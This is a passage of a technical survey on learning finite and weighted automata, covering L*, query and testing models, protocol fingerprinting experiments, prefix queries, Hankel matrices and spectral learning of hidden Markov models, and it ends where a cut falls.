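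To tell hidden states apart, the learner must compare how two suffixes g and h are labeled from the same state. L* can query a prefix u followed by each suffix, but Cheng's learner gets only one label per random word. If acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, the learner can average the labels of all words that end in wg, for any short history w, and separately those of all words that end in wh. But the product of these two averages describes two independent runs, which may be in different states when they begin to read w. The learner needs S, the average product of the two labels when both suffixes start from the same state.

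Cheng's solution compares histories of two consecutive lengths. Two runs that read the same letters may reach the same state, and from then on they stay together. Let d be the share of pairs that are still apart after a history of a given length. Averaged over all histories of that length, the product is

J = S + dK,

where K measures the distortion from the separated pairs. One letter later, a few more pairs have met, and the average is J′ = S + xdK, with x slightly below 1. On a typical table K hardly changes, so

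S ≈ (J′ − xJ) / (1 − x).

If J is 0.20, J′ is 0.23 and x is 0.9, then S is 0.5. The learner can also estimate x from the labels. With enough of these products, it can reconstruct the states where long runs end and the transitions between them. On typical tables, a suffix of length proportional to log n distinguishes any two of these states if they differ at all, so the useful suffixes appear in random words often enough.

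"Often enough" here means polynomially often, with an enormous exponent. For a baseline version with words of length n and randomly chosen accepting states, Cheng's bound on the first batch of examples is about n^573,722. Even for n = 2, this number has more than 172,000 digits. The exponent is so large because the proof uses suffixes of about 573,480·log₂ n letters, and each extra letter halves the share of words that end in a given suffix. Much shorter suffixes may be enough in practice. In a test with exact probabilities instead of samples, suffixes of 20 letters were enough to recover the recurrent part of 58 out of 61 random automata with 6, 10 or 16 states. In each of the other three, some pairs of states never lead to the same state, whatever letters follow.

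Cheng's theorem is consistent with Kearns and Valiant's. Kearns and Valiant build a secret key into the transitions of their DFAs, and these DFAs can all belong to the small fraction of tables that Cheng excludes. Their examples also consist of repeated ciphertexts, whereas Cheng's words are uniformly random.

### Membership queries alone

Membership queries let the learner fill in any table, but it has to choose the strings itself. Suppose a language's only member is a password w of length L over k symbols. The smallest DFA for this language has L + 2 states: one for each prefix of w, including ε and w itself, and one for all other strings.

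Even if the learner knows the password's length L and knows that there is exactly one password, the teacher can keep answering no until only one candidate is left. Each answer eliminates at most one candidate, and all the remaining candidates fit the answers so far. With an alphabet of k letters, the learner therefore needs k^L − 1 queries in the worst case. For a password of eight lower-case letters, that is about 209 billion queries, although the DFA has only ten states. Angluin used this argument for binary strings.

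Easwaran (2005), in *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification*, attributes the difficulty to states that are hard to reach. If the learner had a string leading to each state, it could put these strings in S, and the consistency checks of L* would find every suffix it needed. A counterexample helps by leading the learner to a state it has missed. If the target accepts only a password of two or more symbols, the first guess of L* rejects every string, so the only counterexample is the password itself.

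This depends on which guesses the learner may make. In Angluin's version, the learner may propose only languages with a single member. If it wrongly proposes {x}, the teacher can return x as the counterexample, which again eliminates only one candidate.

### Equivalence queries alone

A learner with only equivalence queries finds the password at once, so a proof that they are insufficient needs other languages. Angluin proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (1990) that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn DFAs from equivalence queries alone if every guess must itself be a DFA. The proof uses a large family of small DFAs. For every guess of polynomial size, there is a short string on which almost the whole family disagrees with the guess. The teacher returns this string, which eliminates only the few members that agreed with the guess on it. After polynomially many guesses,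 many members still fit all the answers. The proof needs no cryptographic assumption.

A learner needs only a few equivalence queries if its guesses can be any size. In the majority vote Angluin describes, the learner considers every automaton that still fits the answers and proposes the language of strings that more than half of them accept. Each counterexample then rules out at least half of them. There are 2²⁰ DFAs with four numbered states, two symbols and a fixed start state, so 20 counterexamples are enough to leave only one. However, the first guess combines about a million automata, and this number grows exponentially with the number of states. Membership queries allow L* to keep its guesses small.

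### Random tests in place of equivalence queries

When the target is a black box, the learner can replace the equivalence query with random tests. It draws strings from some distribution, makes a membership query for each, and compares the answers with its hypothesis. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If there is none, the learner accepts the hypothesis.

The number of tests follows from the two PAC parameters, the permitted error α and the permitted probability of failure δ. A guess with an error above α passes one test with probability below 1 − α, and q independent tests with probability below (1 − α)^q, which is at most e^(−αq). Number the guesses i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and allow guess i a failure probability of δ/2^(i+1). These probabilities add up to at most δ, however many guesses there are. Setting e^(−αq) equal to δ/2^(i+1) and solving for q gives

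q = (1/α)·(ln(1/δ) + (i + 1)·ln 2),

rounded up. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, guess 0 needs 369 tests and guess 9 needs 993. Ten guesses need 6,813 tests altogether.

With probability at least 95%, the guess that the learner accepts is then wrong on at most 1% of strings from the same distribution. The bound does not cover any particular string or any other distribution. If the target is the eight-letter password and the tests are uniformly random eight-letter strings, the guess that rejects everything is wrong on one string in 209 billion. It will almost certainly pass all 369 tests, and it easily meets the PAC standard. If the tests came from a log of successful logins instead, the first test would show that the guess is wrong.

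L* with random tests is an efficient PAC algorithm for DFAs. This is consistent with the cryptographic result because the learner also has membership queries. In Kearns and Valiant's setting, making a membership query would mean asking the owner of the secret key to decrypt part of a ciphertext chosen by the learner.

### Where membership queries do not help

In 1991 Angluin and Michael Kharitonov showed that prediction remains hard even with membership queries for several richer classes, including Boolean formulas, context-free grammars, intersections of DFAs and *nondeterministic finite automata* (NFAs). An NFA may have several next states for the same symbol, and it accepts a string if at least one path leads to an accepting state. Angluin and Kharitonov's proof used cryptosystems designed to stay secure even if an attacker can have other ciphertexts decrypted.

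Intersections of DFAs show why these classes are harder to learn than single DFAs. The cryptographic DFA needs many identical copies of its input. The copies always match in the random examples, but a learner with membership queries can submit strings whose copies differ, and the answers can expose how the DFA works. In an intersection, one DFA can do the decryption while others reject every string whose copies differ, so such queries reveal nothing.

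L* can still learn the languages of these machines exactly, but the number of queries it needs depends on the size of the smallest DFA. A single DFA for the intersection of r DFAs with n states each may need up to n^r states. An NFA with 21 states can recognise the strings over {a, b} whose twentieth symbol from the end is a, but the smallest DFA for this language has 2²⁰ states, one for each possible sequence of the last 20 symbols.

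### Testing real systems

Engineers who learn models of devices often replace the equivalence query with *conformance testing*, which builds test strings from the guess. In the Wp method, each test has three parts. The first leads to a state of the guess, the second is a sequence of h further inputs, and the third checks whether the device has reached the expected state. The method tries every middle sequence from every state. If the device has at most h more states than the guess, the tests will reveal any difference between them.

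With k inputs there are k^h middle sequences for each state. For a device with 32 inputs, that is 1,024 if h is 2 and more than a million if h is 4. No method can avoid exponential growth in every case. For example, the guess that rejects everything has L + 1 fewer states than the password automaton, and a test suite that is certain to find the password must contain all k^L candidates.

Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World*, measured what happens when the tests fall short of this. They wanted to identify which implementation of a network protocol a device is running, for example to check for known vulnerabilities. Their largest benchmark contained 596 implementations of the security protocol TLS, with only 22 different models among them, each with between 6 and 14 states.

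The first experiment used L# to learn every implementation from scratch. This took about 2.6 million interactions (inputs and resets), and the learned model was wrong for 75.9% of the implementations. With more thorough tests it took 14.3 million interactions, and 32.6% were still wrong. L# always finds the correct model if its equivalence queries get correct answers, so these errors arose because the tests used to answer those queries missed differences between the model and the implementation.

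The usual alternative is *fingerprinting*, which runs a few sequences chosen to tell known models apart. It works well if the list of models is complete. When Kruger and colleagues removed half of the 22 models, 45.9% of the matches were wrong. Only 2.2% of the implementations failed to match any model, so the method rarely revealed that a model was missing.

The INFERNAL algorithm follows fingerprinting with a conformance test. It learns a new model only if the match fails, and then reuses parts of the models it already has. Starting from 11 of the 22 TLS models, it needed 3.5 million interactions and misidentified 0.7% of the implementations, while learning from scratch needed 14.2 million and misidentified 32.9%.

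Kruger and colleagues also tested models of SSH, Bluetooth Low Energy and the messaging protocol MQTT, with up to 66 states. The choice of conformance test affected the results more than the choice of learning or fingerprinting algorithm. The Wp method with h = 2 led to almost no errors but needed many more interactions. A variant that tries random middle sequences instead of all of them needs fewer interactions, and it led to fewer errors than completely random strings for the same number of interactions.

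Outside such experiments, nobody has the true model to compare with. Kruger and colleagues recommend learning the same device several times with different random choices, and doubling the number of tests until every run gives the same model. This check is sensible, but all the runs could still miss the same hard-to-reach state.

### Teachers that answer more or less

Some black boxes return more than a yes or no. A program that reads JSON, a common text format for data, can often report where an invalid input went wrong. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) uses this information in *prefix queries*, which have three possible answers: the string is valid, it is invalid but has a valid continuation, or it is a *dead prefix*, which no continuation can make valid.

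Prefix queries make the password easy to find. The learner tries first letters until it finds one that is not a dead prefix, then does the same for the second letter, and so on. For a password of eight lower-case letters, it needs at most 26 × 8 = 208 queries instead of 209 billion.

Fernando and colleagues developed PL*, a version of L* that uses prefix queries. Every extension of a dead prefix is also dead, so PL* can fill in the entries for those extensions without querying them. They proved that PL* always needs fewer queries than L* if the language has dead prefixes, and in their experiments it also used less time and memory.

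The language of strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's has no dead prefixes, because adding at most two symbols makes any string valid. The language of all strings except one password w has none either, because w can be extended to a valid string. In these languages, a prefix query gives the learner no more information than a membership query, so prefix queries cannot replace equivalence queries for every language. For practical use, Fernando and colleagues adapted PL* to work without equivalence queries, and they report that it still learned a range of realistic input languages accurately.

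Stan and colleagues study the opposite case, a teacher that may answer "don't know" because several languages would be acceptable. For example, to prove that a system never reaches a bad configuration, it is enough to find a set of configurations that contains all the initial ones and none of the bad ones, and that the system cannot leave once inside. A configuration that is neither reachable nor able to lead to a bad one may be inside or outside this set. The teacher has no definite answer for such a configuration, but it may know that if one configuration is in the set, another must be too, because the system can move from the first to the second.

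The learner's table now has gaps, and filling them is the kind of problem that Gold proved hard. Stan and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical conditions. The solver looks for a way to fill the gaps that gives a valid automaton and is consistent with the if-then facts. If none exists, the conflicting conditions show which prefixes to add. If some acceptable language has a DFA with n states, the algorithm needs to add prefixes at most n − 1 times, although the number of prefixes may grow exponentially.

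On a benchmark of separating two given languages, the algorithm solved 98% of the problems in an average of 6 seconds. An earlier tool, which keeps a queue of alternative tables, solved 96% in an average of 24 seconds. With the if-then facts, the algorithm also solved 23 of 28 problems that required proving a system safe. It solved 17 when the teacher replaced every "don't know" with no, and 18 when the teacher replaced it with yes.

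Researchers can vary the learner as well as the teacher. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write a regular expression, a formula that describes a regular language. A program compared each proposal with the target and returned counterexamples, but the models could not make membership queries. The targets had DFAs with three to nine states.

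The hardest group of expressions had repetition operators nested four deep. From random examples alone, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B found the correct language in 3.2% of runs. The rate rose to 23.8% with counterexamples, and to 38.1% when the model also reviewed its earlier mistakes and repaired expressions that contradicted the examples. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached 85.7% with the same procedure. On a second set of expressions, closer to those programmers use, the success rate on the hardest group rose from 38.9% to 74.1%.

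The form of the counterexamples also mattered. Liu and colleagues grouped similar strings into patterns, such as one that allows any digit in a certain position. With repetition nested two deep, this grouping raised the success rate from 47.6% to 85.7%.

These targets are small enough for L* to learn with certainty if it can also make membership queries. For a target with nine states and a three-symbol alphabet, the version that uses Rivest and Schapire's binary search needs fewer than 400 membership queries and at most nine equivalence queries, if no counterexample is longer than 32 symbols.

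## Weighted automata, Hankel matrices and spectral learning

L* stops because a regular language has only finitely many different rows. A box that returns numbers can have infinitely many, even if it computes something simple. For example, if the box counts the a's in a string over {a, b}, the prefixes ε, a, aa and aaa have the entries 0, 1, 2 and 3 under the suffix ε. Each longer run of a's also has a different row, so a learner that creates a state for each new row would never finish. But two of these rows are enough to calculate all the others, and algorithms for *weighted automata* rely on such relations.

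### One matrix for each symbol

A weighted automaton with n states consists of a row vector ι of n initial weights, a column vector τ of n final weights, and an n × n matrix A_σ for each symbol σ. To find the value of a string, start with ι, multiply by one matrix for each symbol in turn, and finally multiply by τ. For example,

f(aba) = ι A_a A_b A_a τ.

For a longer string u, A_u is the product of the matrices of its symbols. The vector ιA_u corresponds to the current state of a DFA, and its n coordinates are the "states". The weights can be any real numbers, including negative ones.

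A DFA is the special case in which ι has a 1 for the start state, τ has a 1 for each accepting state, and A_σ has a 1 in row i and column j if σ leads from state i to state j. All other entries are 0. The vector always contains a single 1, which marks the current state, and the final value is 1 for accepted strings and 0 for the rest.

For a nondeterministic automaton, the same construction counts the accepting paths. The language of strings whose twentieth symbol from the end is *a* has a 21-state NFA with at most one accepting path per string. A weighted automaton with 21 states therefore outputs 1 for strings in the language and 0 for all others, although the smallest DFA needs 2²⁰ states.

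Hidden Markov models also fit the definition, as Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, explain. The vector ι holds the initial probabilities, every entry of τ is 1, and the entry of A_x in row i and column j is O(x|i)·T(j|i), the probability of emitting x in state i and then moving to state j. Consider again the HMM with two equally likely initial states that stays in its state with probability 0.9 and emits a with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.2 in the other. Writing matrices row by row, we get

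A_a = [[0.81, 0.09], [0.02, 0.18]] and A_b = [[0.09, 0.01], [0.08, 0.72]].

After the prefix a, the vector is (0.415, 0.135). Its entries add up to 0.55, the probability that the sequence begins with a. After ab they add up to 0.1495, so the forecast probability of b after a is 0.1495/0.55, or about 0.27. The model has infinitely many such vectors, but each has only two coordinates.

### The rank theorem

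The *Hankel matrix* H of a function f has a row for every prefix u, a column for every suffix v, and the entry f(uv) where they meet. The observation table of L* is a finite block of this matrix. The matrix is very redundant. Balle, Carreras and colleagues (2013) point out in *Spectral learning of weighted automata* that the value of a string with t symbols appears t + 1 times, once for each place where the string can be cut into a prefix and a suffix.

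The *rank* of a matrix is the size of its largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. Jack Carlyle and Azaria Paz in 1971 and Michel Fliess in 1974 proved that a weighted automaton can compute f if and only if H has finite rank, and that the rank is then the smallest number of states such an automaton can have. *Regularity as seen by Alice and Bob* (2026) presents this as the Myhill-Nerode theorem for weighted automata.

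Suppose first that an automaton with n states computes f. Cutting a string into u and v gives

f(uv) = (ιA_u)(A_vτ).

Let P be the matrix whose rows are the vectors ιA_u, and S the matrix whose columns are the vectors A_vτ. Then H = PS. Since P has n columns, the rank of H is at most n.

Conversely, if H has rank r, there are r prefixes u₁, …, u_r whose rows are linearly independent, and every row of H is a weighted sum of these rows. The weights for the row of u_iσ form row i of the matrix A_σ, and the weights for the row of ε form ι. The vector τ lists the values f(u₁), …, f(u_r).

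This automaton computes f because a linear relation between rows still holds when the same symbol is appended to each row's prefix. The entry of row(uσ) in column v is the entry of row(u) in column σv. So if row(u) is a weighted sum of the chosen rows, row(uσ) is the same weighted sum of the rows of u₁σ, …, u_rσ. After any prefix u, the automaton's vector therefore contains the weights that produce row(u) from the chosen rows, and multiplying by τ gives the entry of row(u) in column ε, which is f(u).

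The rank cannot exceed the number of different rows, so a weighted automaton never needs more states than a DFA for the same language. For strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, both need four states. Under the suffixes ε, a, b and ab, the four different rows each have a single 1 in a different place, so the rank is 4. For a password of length L, the weighted automaton needs one state fewer than the DFA, because the row of the prefixes that cannot lead to the password contains only zeros. In control theory, according to *Discrete-time polynomial systems with inputs and outputs* (2026), a generalised Hankel matrix of finite rank also characterises linear systems that switch between several modes.

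### Counting the a's

If u contains n a's, its entry under any suffix v is n plus the number of a's in v. It follows that

row(u) = n·row(a) − (n − 1)·row(ε),

so the matrix has rank 2. To find a two-state automaton, we need only the prefixes ε and a and the suffixes ε and a:

| prefix | ε | a |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 2 |

This block is H = [[0, 1], [1, 2]]. We also need a block H_σ for each symbol σ, with entries f(uσv). Putting an a between u and v raises every count by one, so H_a = [[1, 2], [2, 3]]. Putting a b there leaves the counts unchanged, so H_b = H. The three blocks contain the values of only eight different strings.

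The next step is to write H as a product PS. The simplest choice is P = H, with the identity matrix as S. The initial vector is the row of P for the prefix ε, which is (0, 1), and the final vector is the column of S for the suffix ε, which is (1, 0). The matrix for each symbol is H⁻¹H_σ. Since H⁻¹ = [[−2, 1], [1, 0]], this gives

A_a = [[0, −1], [1, 2]],

and A_b is the identity matrix.

On the string a, the vector (0, 1) becomes (1, 2), and multiplying by the final vector picks out the first entry, 1. On aa the vector becomes (2, 3), and the value is 2. After n a's it is (n, n + 1), whose entries are the values of the string read so far and of that string with one more a. The automaton is correct on a string with a million a's, although none of the eight strings had more than three symbols.

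Other factorisations give other automata. With the identity as P and H as S, the initial vector is (1, 0), the final vector is (0, 1) and A_a = [[0, 1], [−1, 2]]. The second row of this matrix encodes row(aa) = 2·row(a) − row(ε). A person would probably choose A_a = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] with the same two vectors, so that the first coordinate stays at 1 and the second counts the a's. All three automata compute the same function. Any invertible matrix M turns an automaton into an equivalent one with initial vector ιM, matrices M⁻¹A_σM and final vector M⁻¹τ, because each M cancels against the next M⁻¹. Balle and colleagues show that all the smallest automata for a function are related in this way.

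The smallest DFA for a language is unique up to the names of its states, whereas the smallest weighted automaton is unique only up to a change of coordinates. A single coordinate of a learned weighted automaton therefore has no meaning of its own. A learner of weighted automata also looks for linearly independent rows, rather than the distinct rows that L* looks for. *An Automata Theory Perspective on Spectral Learning* (Quattoni, Bailly and colleagues, 2012) lists Angluin's work among the precedents of spectral learning.

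### From a block to an automaton

The calculation works for any function of finite rank r. The learner chooses a finite set of prefixes and a finite set of suffixes, both containing ε, and proceeds as follows:

1. Fill in the block H and the blocks H_σ.
2. Write H = PS, where P has r columns and S has r rows.
3. Take the row of P for ε as ι, take the column of S for ε as τ, and set A_σ = P⁺H_σS⁺.

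Here P⁺ is the *pseudo-inverse* of P. It equals the ordinary inverse if P has one, and otherwise gives the least-squares solution.

The block must be *complete*, which means that it has the same rank as the whole Hankel matrix. To see why this is enough, take some smallest automaton for f, with matrices A′_σ. It gives a factorisation H = P′S′ of the same block, and it also gives H_σ = P′A′_σS′. The recipe therefore produces

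A_σ = (P⁺P′) A′_σ (S′S⁺).

The two brackets are inverses, since P⁺P′S′S⁺ = P⁺HS⁺ = P⁺PSS⁺ = I, so the recipe recovers the original automaton in different coordinates. Li, Rabusseau and Preup (2017), in *Nonlinear Weighted Finite Automata*, describe the procedure as compression followed by regression. The factorisation gives each prefix a short vector, and the regression estimates how that vector changes when the next symbol arrives. In their version, neural networks perform both steps, so the changes can be nonlinear.

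*Spectral learning* is named after the way it factorises H, the *singular value decomposition* H = UΛVᵀ. The columns of each of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors. Λ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries, the *singular values*, are positive and in decreasing order. The number of singular values equals the rank of H. The algorithm uses P = HV and S = Vᵀ.

This choice matters when the entries contain errors. With the prefixes and suffixes ε, a and aa, the block for counting a's is [[0, 1, 2], [1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 4]]. It has rank 2, with nonzero singular values 6.87 and 0.87. If the learner records 4.1 instead of 4 for aaaa, the rank rises to 3 and the singular values become 6.93, 0.85 and 0.02. The last is so small that it probably comes from an error. A *truncated* decomposition keeps only the r largest singular values, so setting r = 2 gives a two-state automaton again.

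The values can come from any black box that returns numbers. For instance, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) uses spectral learning on finite Hankel blocks as one step in turning a transformer, the usual architecture of large language models, into a weighted automaton.

### Choosing the prefixes and suffixes

An incomplete block can produce a wrong automaton without warning. Suppose the learner again uses only ε and a, this time for the language of strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. The block H is the identity matrix, so it looks like a perfect block of rank 2. But H_b contains only zeros, because every string in it has exactly one b. The learned automaton is correct on all strings without b's but wrongly assigns 0 to bb. L* would receive bb as a counterexample to an equivalence query, but the basic spectral algorithm makes no such queries.

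Balle, Quattoni and Carreras (2012) note in *Local Loss Optimization in Operator Models* that r well-chosen prefixes and r suffixes are always enough for a complete block, but finding them can be hard. If the target is a password, every entry of the block is 0 unless some prefix and suffix in it join to form the password, and linear algebra does not shorten the search for such a pair.

The prefixes and suffixes are usually all strings up to some length, or those that occur most often in the data. Balle, Quattoni and Carreras also analyse a random method, which draws strings from a distribution, cuts each one at a random place, and adds the first part to the prefixes and the second to the suffixes. If every string has a positive probability, this method finds a complete block with high probability after enough draws. The number of draws needed depends on the target and the distribution, and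 it is again very large for a password that the distribution rarely produces.

### Learning from samples

If f is a probability distribution over strings, the learner can estimate each entry of the Hankel matrix from frequencies in a random sample instead of using membership queries. It can count how often uv occurs as a complete string, how often a string begins with uv, or how many times uv occurs anywhere inside a string. Counting substrings makes fuller use of each string. In the sample {a, ab}, for example, b is never a complete string or a prefix, but it occurs 0.5 times per string on average. Balle and colleagues show that, under a mild condition, the three resulting functions have the same rank, and an automaton for one is easy to convert into an automaton for the others.

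Hsu and colleagues gave an algorithm of this kind for HMMs that uses only the first three symbols of each sampled sequence. The prefixes and suffixes are single symbols, so H contains the frequencies of pairs and H_x the frequencies of triples with x in the middle. The frequencies of single symbols replace the row and column for ε. The algorithm computes one singular value decomposition and a few matrix products. The traditional alternative is *expectation-maximisation* (EM), known for HMMs as the Baum-Welch algorithm. It alternates between guessing the hidden states and adjusting the probabilities, and it can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves.

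The guarantee requires that every hidden state have a positive initial probability and that the emission matrix O and the transition matrix T both have rank m, the number of hidden states. The condition on O excludes a state whose emission probabilities are a mixture of those of other states, since a learner could confuse that state with the mixture. Under these conditions the matrix of pair probabilities has rank m, so the block is complete.

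Learning HMMs in general is hard under cryptographic assumptions, as it is for DFAs, but the rank condition excludes the HMMs constructed in the hardness proof. The algorithm also returns only a weighted automaton, whose coordinates are linear combinations of the hidden-state probabilities, and does not determine O and T.

*Grammatical Inference as a Principal Component Analysis Problem* (Bailly, Denis and Ralaivola, 2009) covers all distributions that a weighted automaton can compute, including every distribution over finite strings that an HMM can produce and some that no HMM can. Its algorithm treats the estimated row of each prefix as a point in a high-dimensional space and finds the r-dimensional subspace closest to all the points. The target only needs to have finite rank, but the guarantee is less specific. The estimated relations between rows approach the true ones at a rate of 1/√N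 for a sample of N strings, but the paper does not calculate how large N has to be for a given accuracy.

They also use the method to estimate the rank. In one example with 1,000 strings from a two-state automaton, the three largest eigenvalues (which here correspond to squared singular values) were 0.771, 0.214 and 0.006. The drop after the second suggests two states. The squared distance between the learned and true distributions was also smallest with two states, at 0.00015, compared with 0.0176 for one and 0.00023 for three. For a five-state automaton, 1,000 strings gave an estimate of three states, but 5,000 were enough to find the right number.

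### How errors depend on singular values and length

Hsu and colleagues do calculate a sample size. Let α be the permitted total error, summed over all strings of length t, and δ the permitted probability of failure. Then it is enough that

N ≥ C·(t²/α²)·[m/(σ_O²σ_H⁴) + m·n₀/(σ_O²σ_H²)]·ln(1/δ),

where C is a constant and σ_O and σ_H are the m-th largest singular values of O and of the pair matrix. The number n₀ counts only the symbols that make up nearly all of the data. A language with a huge vocabulary of rare words can therefore still have a moderate n₀.

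The singular values appear in the denominators because the algorithm has to invert the pair matrix. Denis, Gybels and Habrard (2013), in *Dimension-free Concentration Bounds on Hankel Matrices for Spectral Learning*, express the same dependence geometrically. If θ is the angle between the true subspace and the one estimated from a sample, then

|sin θ| ≤ ‖Ĥ − H‖ / σ,

where Ĥ is the estimated block, σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of H, and ‖ ‖ means the largest singular value of a matrix.

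The two-state HMM shows how quickly the bound can deteriorate. Its pair matrix is [[0.4005, 0.1495], [0.1495, 0.3005]], with singular values 0.508 and 0.193. If the process stays in its state with probability 0.55 instead of 0.9, the smaller value falls to 0.024, and the first term in the brackets grows about 4,000-fold. The hidden state then changes almost at random, so neighbouring symbols contain little information about each other, and the learner needs much more data to detect their dependence. At a probability of exactly 0.5, the smaller value is 0 and the guarantee no longer applies, but successive symbols are independent and a one-state automaton describes them perfectly. The hardest targets are therefore those with a weak dependence that the learner still has to model.

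In experiments with 40 random targets, Balle, Quattoni and Carreras found that targets with smaller singular values were generally harder to learn, though there were exceptions. For example, with 200,000 training sequences, the error was 0.040 for a target whose smallest singular value was around 0.01, but 0.015 for one whose smallest singular value was around 0.001.

The automaton multiplies one estimated matrix per symbol, so errors could in principle grow exponentially with string length. Hsu and colleagues show that, for a string of length t, the matrices contribute at most about (1 + Δ)^t − 1 to the total error, where Δ is the combined error of all the matrices. If Δ is 0.001, this is 0.105 for 100 symbols, close to the sum of 100 such errors, and 1.72 for 1,000 symbols. To keep the total error fixed, Δ must shrink in proportion to 1/t. Since sampling errors shrink as 1/√N, where N is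 the sample size, the required sample grows as t².

Hsu and colleagues give a second bound, for the error of the next-symbol probabilities, that doesn't grow with t, because each observed symbol provides information about the current hidden state and so corrects earlier errors. This result requires every entry of every matrix A_x to be above some positive constant, which excludes HMMs with impossible transitions or emissions. The required sample size also grows faster than in the first bound as the permitted error shrinks.

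All these results depend on how close Ĥ is to H. Older bounds on the distance grow with the size of the block, which suggests using small blocks. Denis and colleagues proved a bound without this dependence. For any s > 0,

‖Ĥ − H‖ ≤ √(2ℓs/N) + 2s/(3N)

with probability at least 1 − 2s/(eˢ − s − 1), where ℓ is the average string length plus one. The bound holds even for the whole infinite matrix.

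Denis and colleagues tested the new bound on problems from PAutomaC, a competition in learning probabilistic automata. On one problem, with 20,000 strings of average length 7.2, the new bound was 0.067 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.191 for an older one. The actual distance was 0.0052, so even the new bound was very loose. In a further test with blocks of 3,000 columns and between 70 and 3,000 rows, the largest block gave the most accurate subspace in nine of eleven problems, but in six of the eleven even the best subspace was quite far from the true one. They conclude that limited computing power is the only good reason to restrict the size of the block.

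The counting method also affects the distance. In the same problem, the distance was 0.0141 when the entries counted how often a string begins with uv. It fell to 0.0067 with a compromise that halves the weight of an occurrence for each symbol after uv.

### Negative probabilities and other failures

The algorithm can fail on an HMM that violates the rank condition, even if the learner knows all the probabilities exactly. Suppose three hidden states follow each other in a cycle and emit a, a and b, and the process starts in each with probability 1/3. It produces aabaab…, abaaba… or baabaa…. O cannot have rank 3 because there are only two symbols.

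The pair matrix is [[1/3, 1/3], [1/3, 0]], and the algorithm finds a two-state automaton that is right on every string of up to three symbols. For a run of n a's, it gives 1 − n/3, which is correct for one, two and three a's. But the "probability" of aaaa is −1/3, and longer runs get even lower values. The entries are already exact, so more data would not help. With the longer prefixes and suffixes aa, ab and ba, the block has rank 3 and the recipe finds the right automaton. Hsu and colleagues suggest the same remedy for two hidden states that emit the same symbols but have different transitions.

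*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses a topic model in which each document has one hidden topic, and its words are independent given that topic. The rank of the model's Hankel matrix is at most the number of topics. If there are more topics than vocabulary words, a block of single words has too few rows to be complete, so the learner needs longer prefixes and suffixes. The paper calculates the singular values and the number of samples required for single words and for pairs.

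The algorithm still works under some violations of the rank condition. Sajid Siddiqi, Byron Boots and Geoffrey Gordon showed that its m-state version also applies to certain HMMs with more than m hidden states, provided that their transition matrix has rank m.

Negative values can also occur with a complete block, because the entries estimated from a sample contain errors and the recipe does not force the outputs to be probabilities. The outputs may also fail to add up to one. This is a practical problem because the standard measures for language models use the logarithm of each probability. For this reason, Balle and colleagues counted wrong predictions in their experiments instead.

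The simplest repair is to replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Hsu and colleagues note that this can only reduce the total error over strings of a given length, but the results may still not add up to one. Bailly and colleagues instead generate strings symbol by symbol. At each step, they add up the automaton's values for all strings that continue with a given symbol, replace negative totals with 0, rescale the totals so that they add up to one, and draw the next symbol. This always defines a probability distribution, and if the automaton's total error is small, the new distribution's error is of the same order.

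In 2011, Raphaël Bailly proposed another solution, which is to model each probability as the square of a weighted automaton's output so that it cannot be negative. Li and colleagues point out that a weighted automaton can also compute the squared function, but it may need many more states because squaring can raise the rank. If the original function has rank k, the rank of its square can be as high as k(k + 1)/2, which is 55 when k is 10.

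Gybels, Denis and Habrard (2014), in *Some improvements of the spectral learning approach for probabilistic grammatical inference*, start the Baum-Welch algorithm from the spectral result, which it then adjusts to make the observed data more likely. Results from Balle, Quattoni and Carreras suggest why this combination is attractive. They trained models on 39,832 English sentences, with each word replaced by its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and measured how often the models mispredicted the next part of speech. The spectral method's error rate fell from 65.1% to 61.3% as the block grew from 12 to 500 prefixes and suffixes. EM reached 57.9%, but took about 100 times as long to train.

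In a Hankel matrix, all entries for the same string are equal, but after truncation they generally differ. Gybels and colleagues also address this problem, using *structured low-rank approximation* to look for a nearby low-rank matrix in which these entries are still equal.

Balle, Quattoni and Carreras truncate by minimising the prediction error on the block plus a penalty on the singular values of the matrices A_σ. The learner can adjust the balance between the two continuously, rather than choosing a whole number of states. For the target with a smallest singular value around 0.01, this reduced the error from 0.040 to 0.032.

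The learner has a different problem when f is not the distribution that produces the sample. It sees some strings with their values, and many entries of the block are missing. Balle and Mohri (2012), in *Spectral Learning of General Weighted Automata via Constrained Matrix Completion*, estimate the missing entries with a matrix-completion method and then apply the spectral algorithm. They prove bounds on the error for new strings from the same distribution as the sample.

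## Learning weighted and probabilistic automata from exact answers

A learner that applies the spectral method to a fixed block of the Hankel matrix cannot detect when the block is too small. If it can also make equivalence queries, it can use the counterexamples to find the missing prefixes and suffixes. Francesco Bergadano and Stefano Varricchio built an algorithm on this idea in the 1990s, at first for rational weights. Balle and Mohri, in *Learning Weighted Automata*, describe it as a direct generalisation of L*.

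A membership query now returns the value f(u) of a string u. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a weighted automaton, and a counterexample is a string to which the automaton assigns the wrong value.

### Independent rows instead of distinct rows

L* creates a state for every row it has not seen before. Bergadano and Varricchio's learner does so only if the row is *linearly independent* of the rows it already has, which means that no weighted sum of them equals it. The learner keeps the prefixes S, the suffixes E and the extensions of L*, and repeats three steps:

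1. If the row of some extension is not a weighted sum of the rows in S, move that extension into S. The table is *closed* when no such extension is left.
2. Write the row of each extension as a weighted sum of the rows in S, use the weights as the entries of the matrices A_σ, and submit the resulting automaton.
3. If the teacher returns a counterexample, remove its longest prefix that is in S and the symbol after that, and add the remaining string and all its suffixes to E.

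The learner needs no consistency check, because independent rows are never equal.

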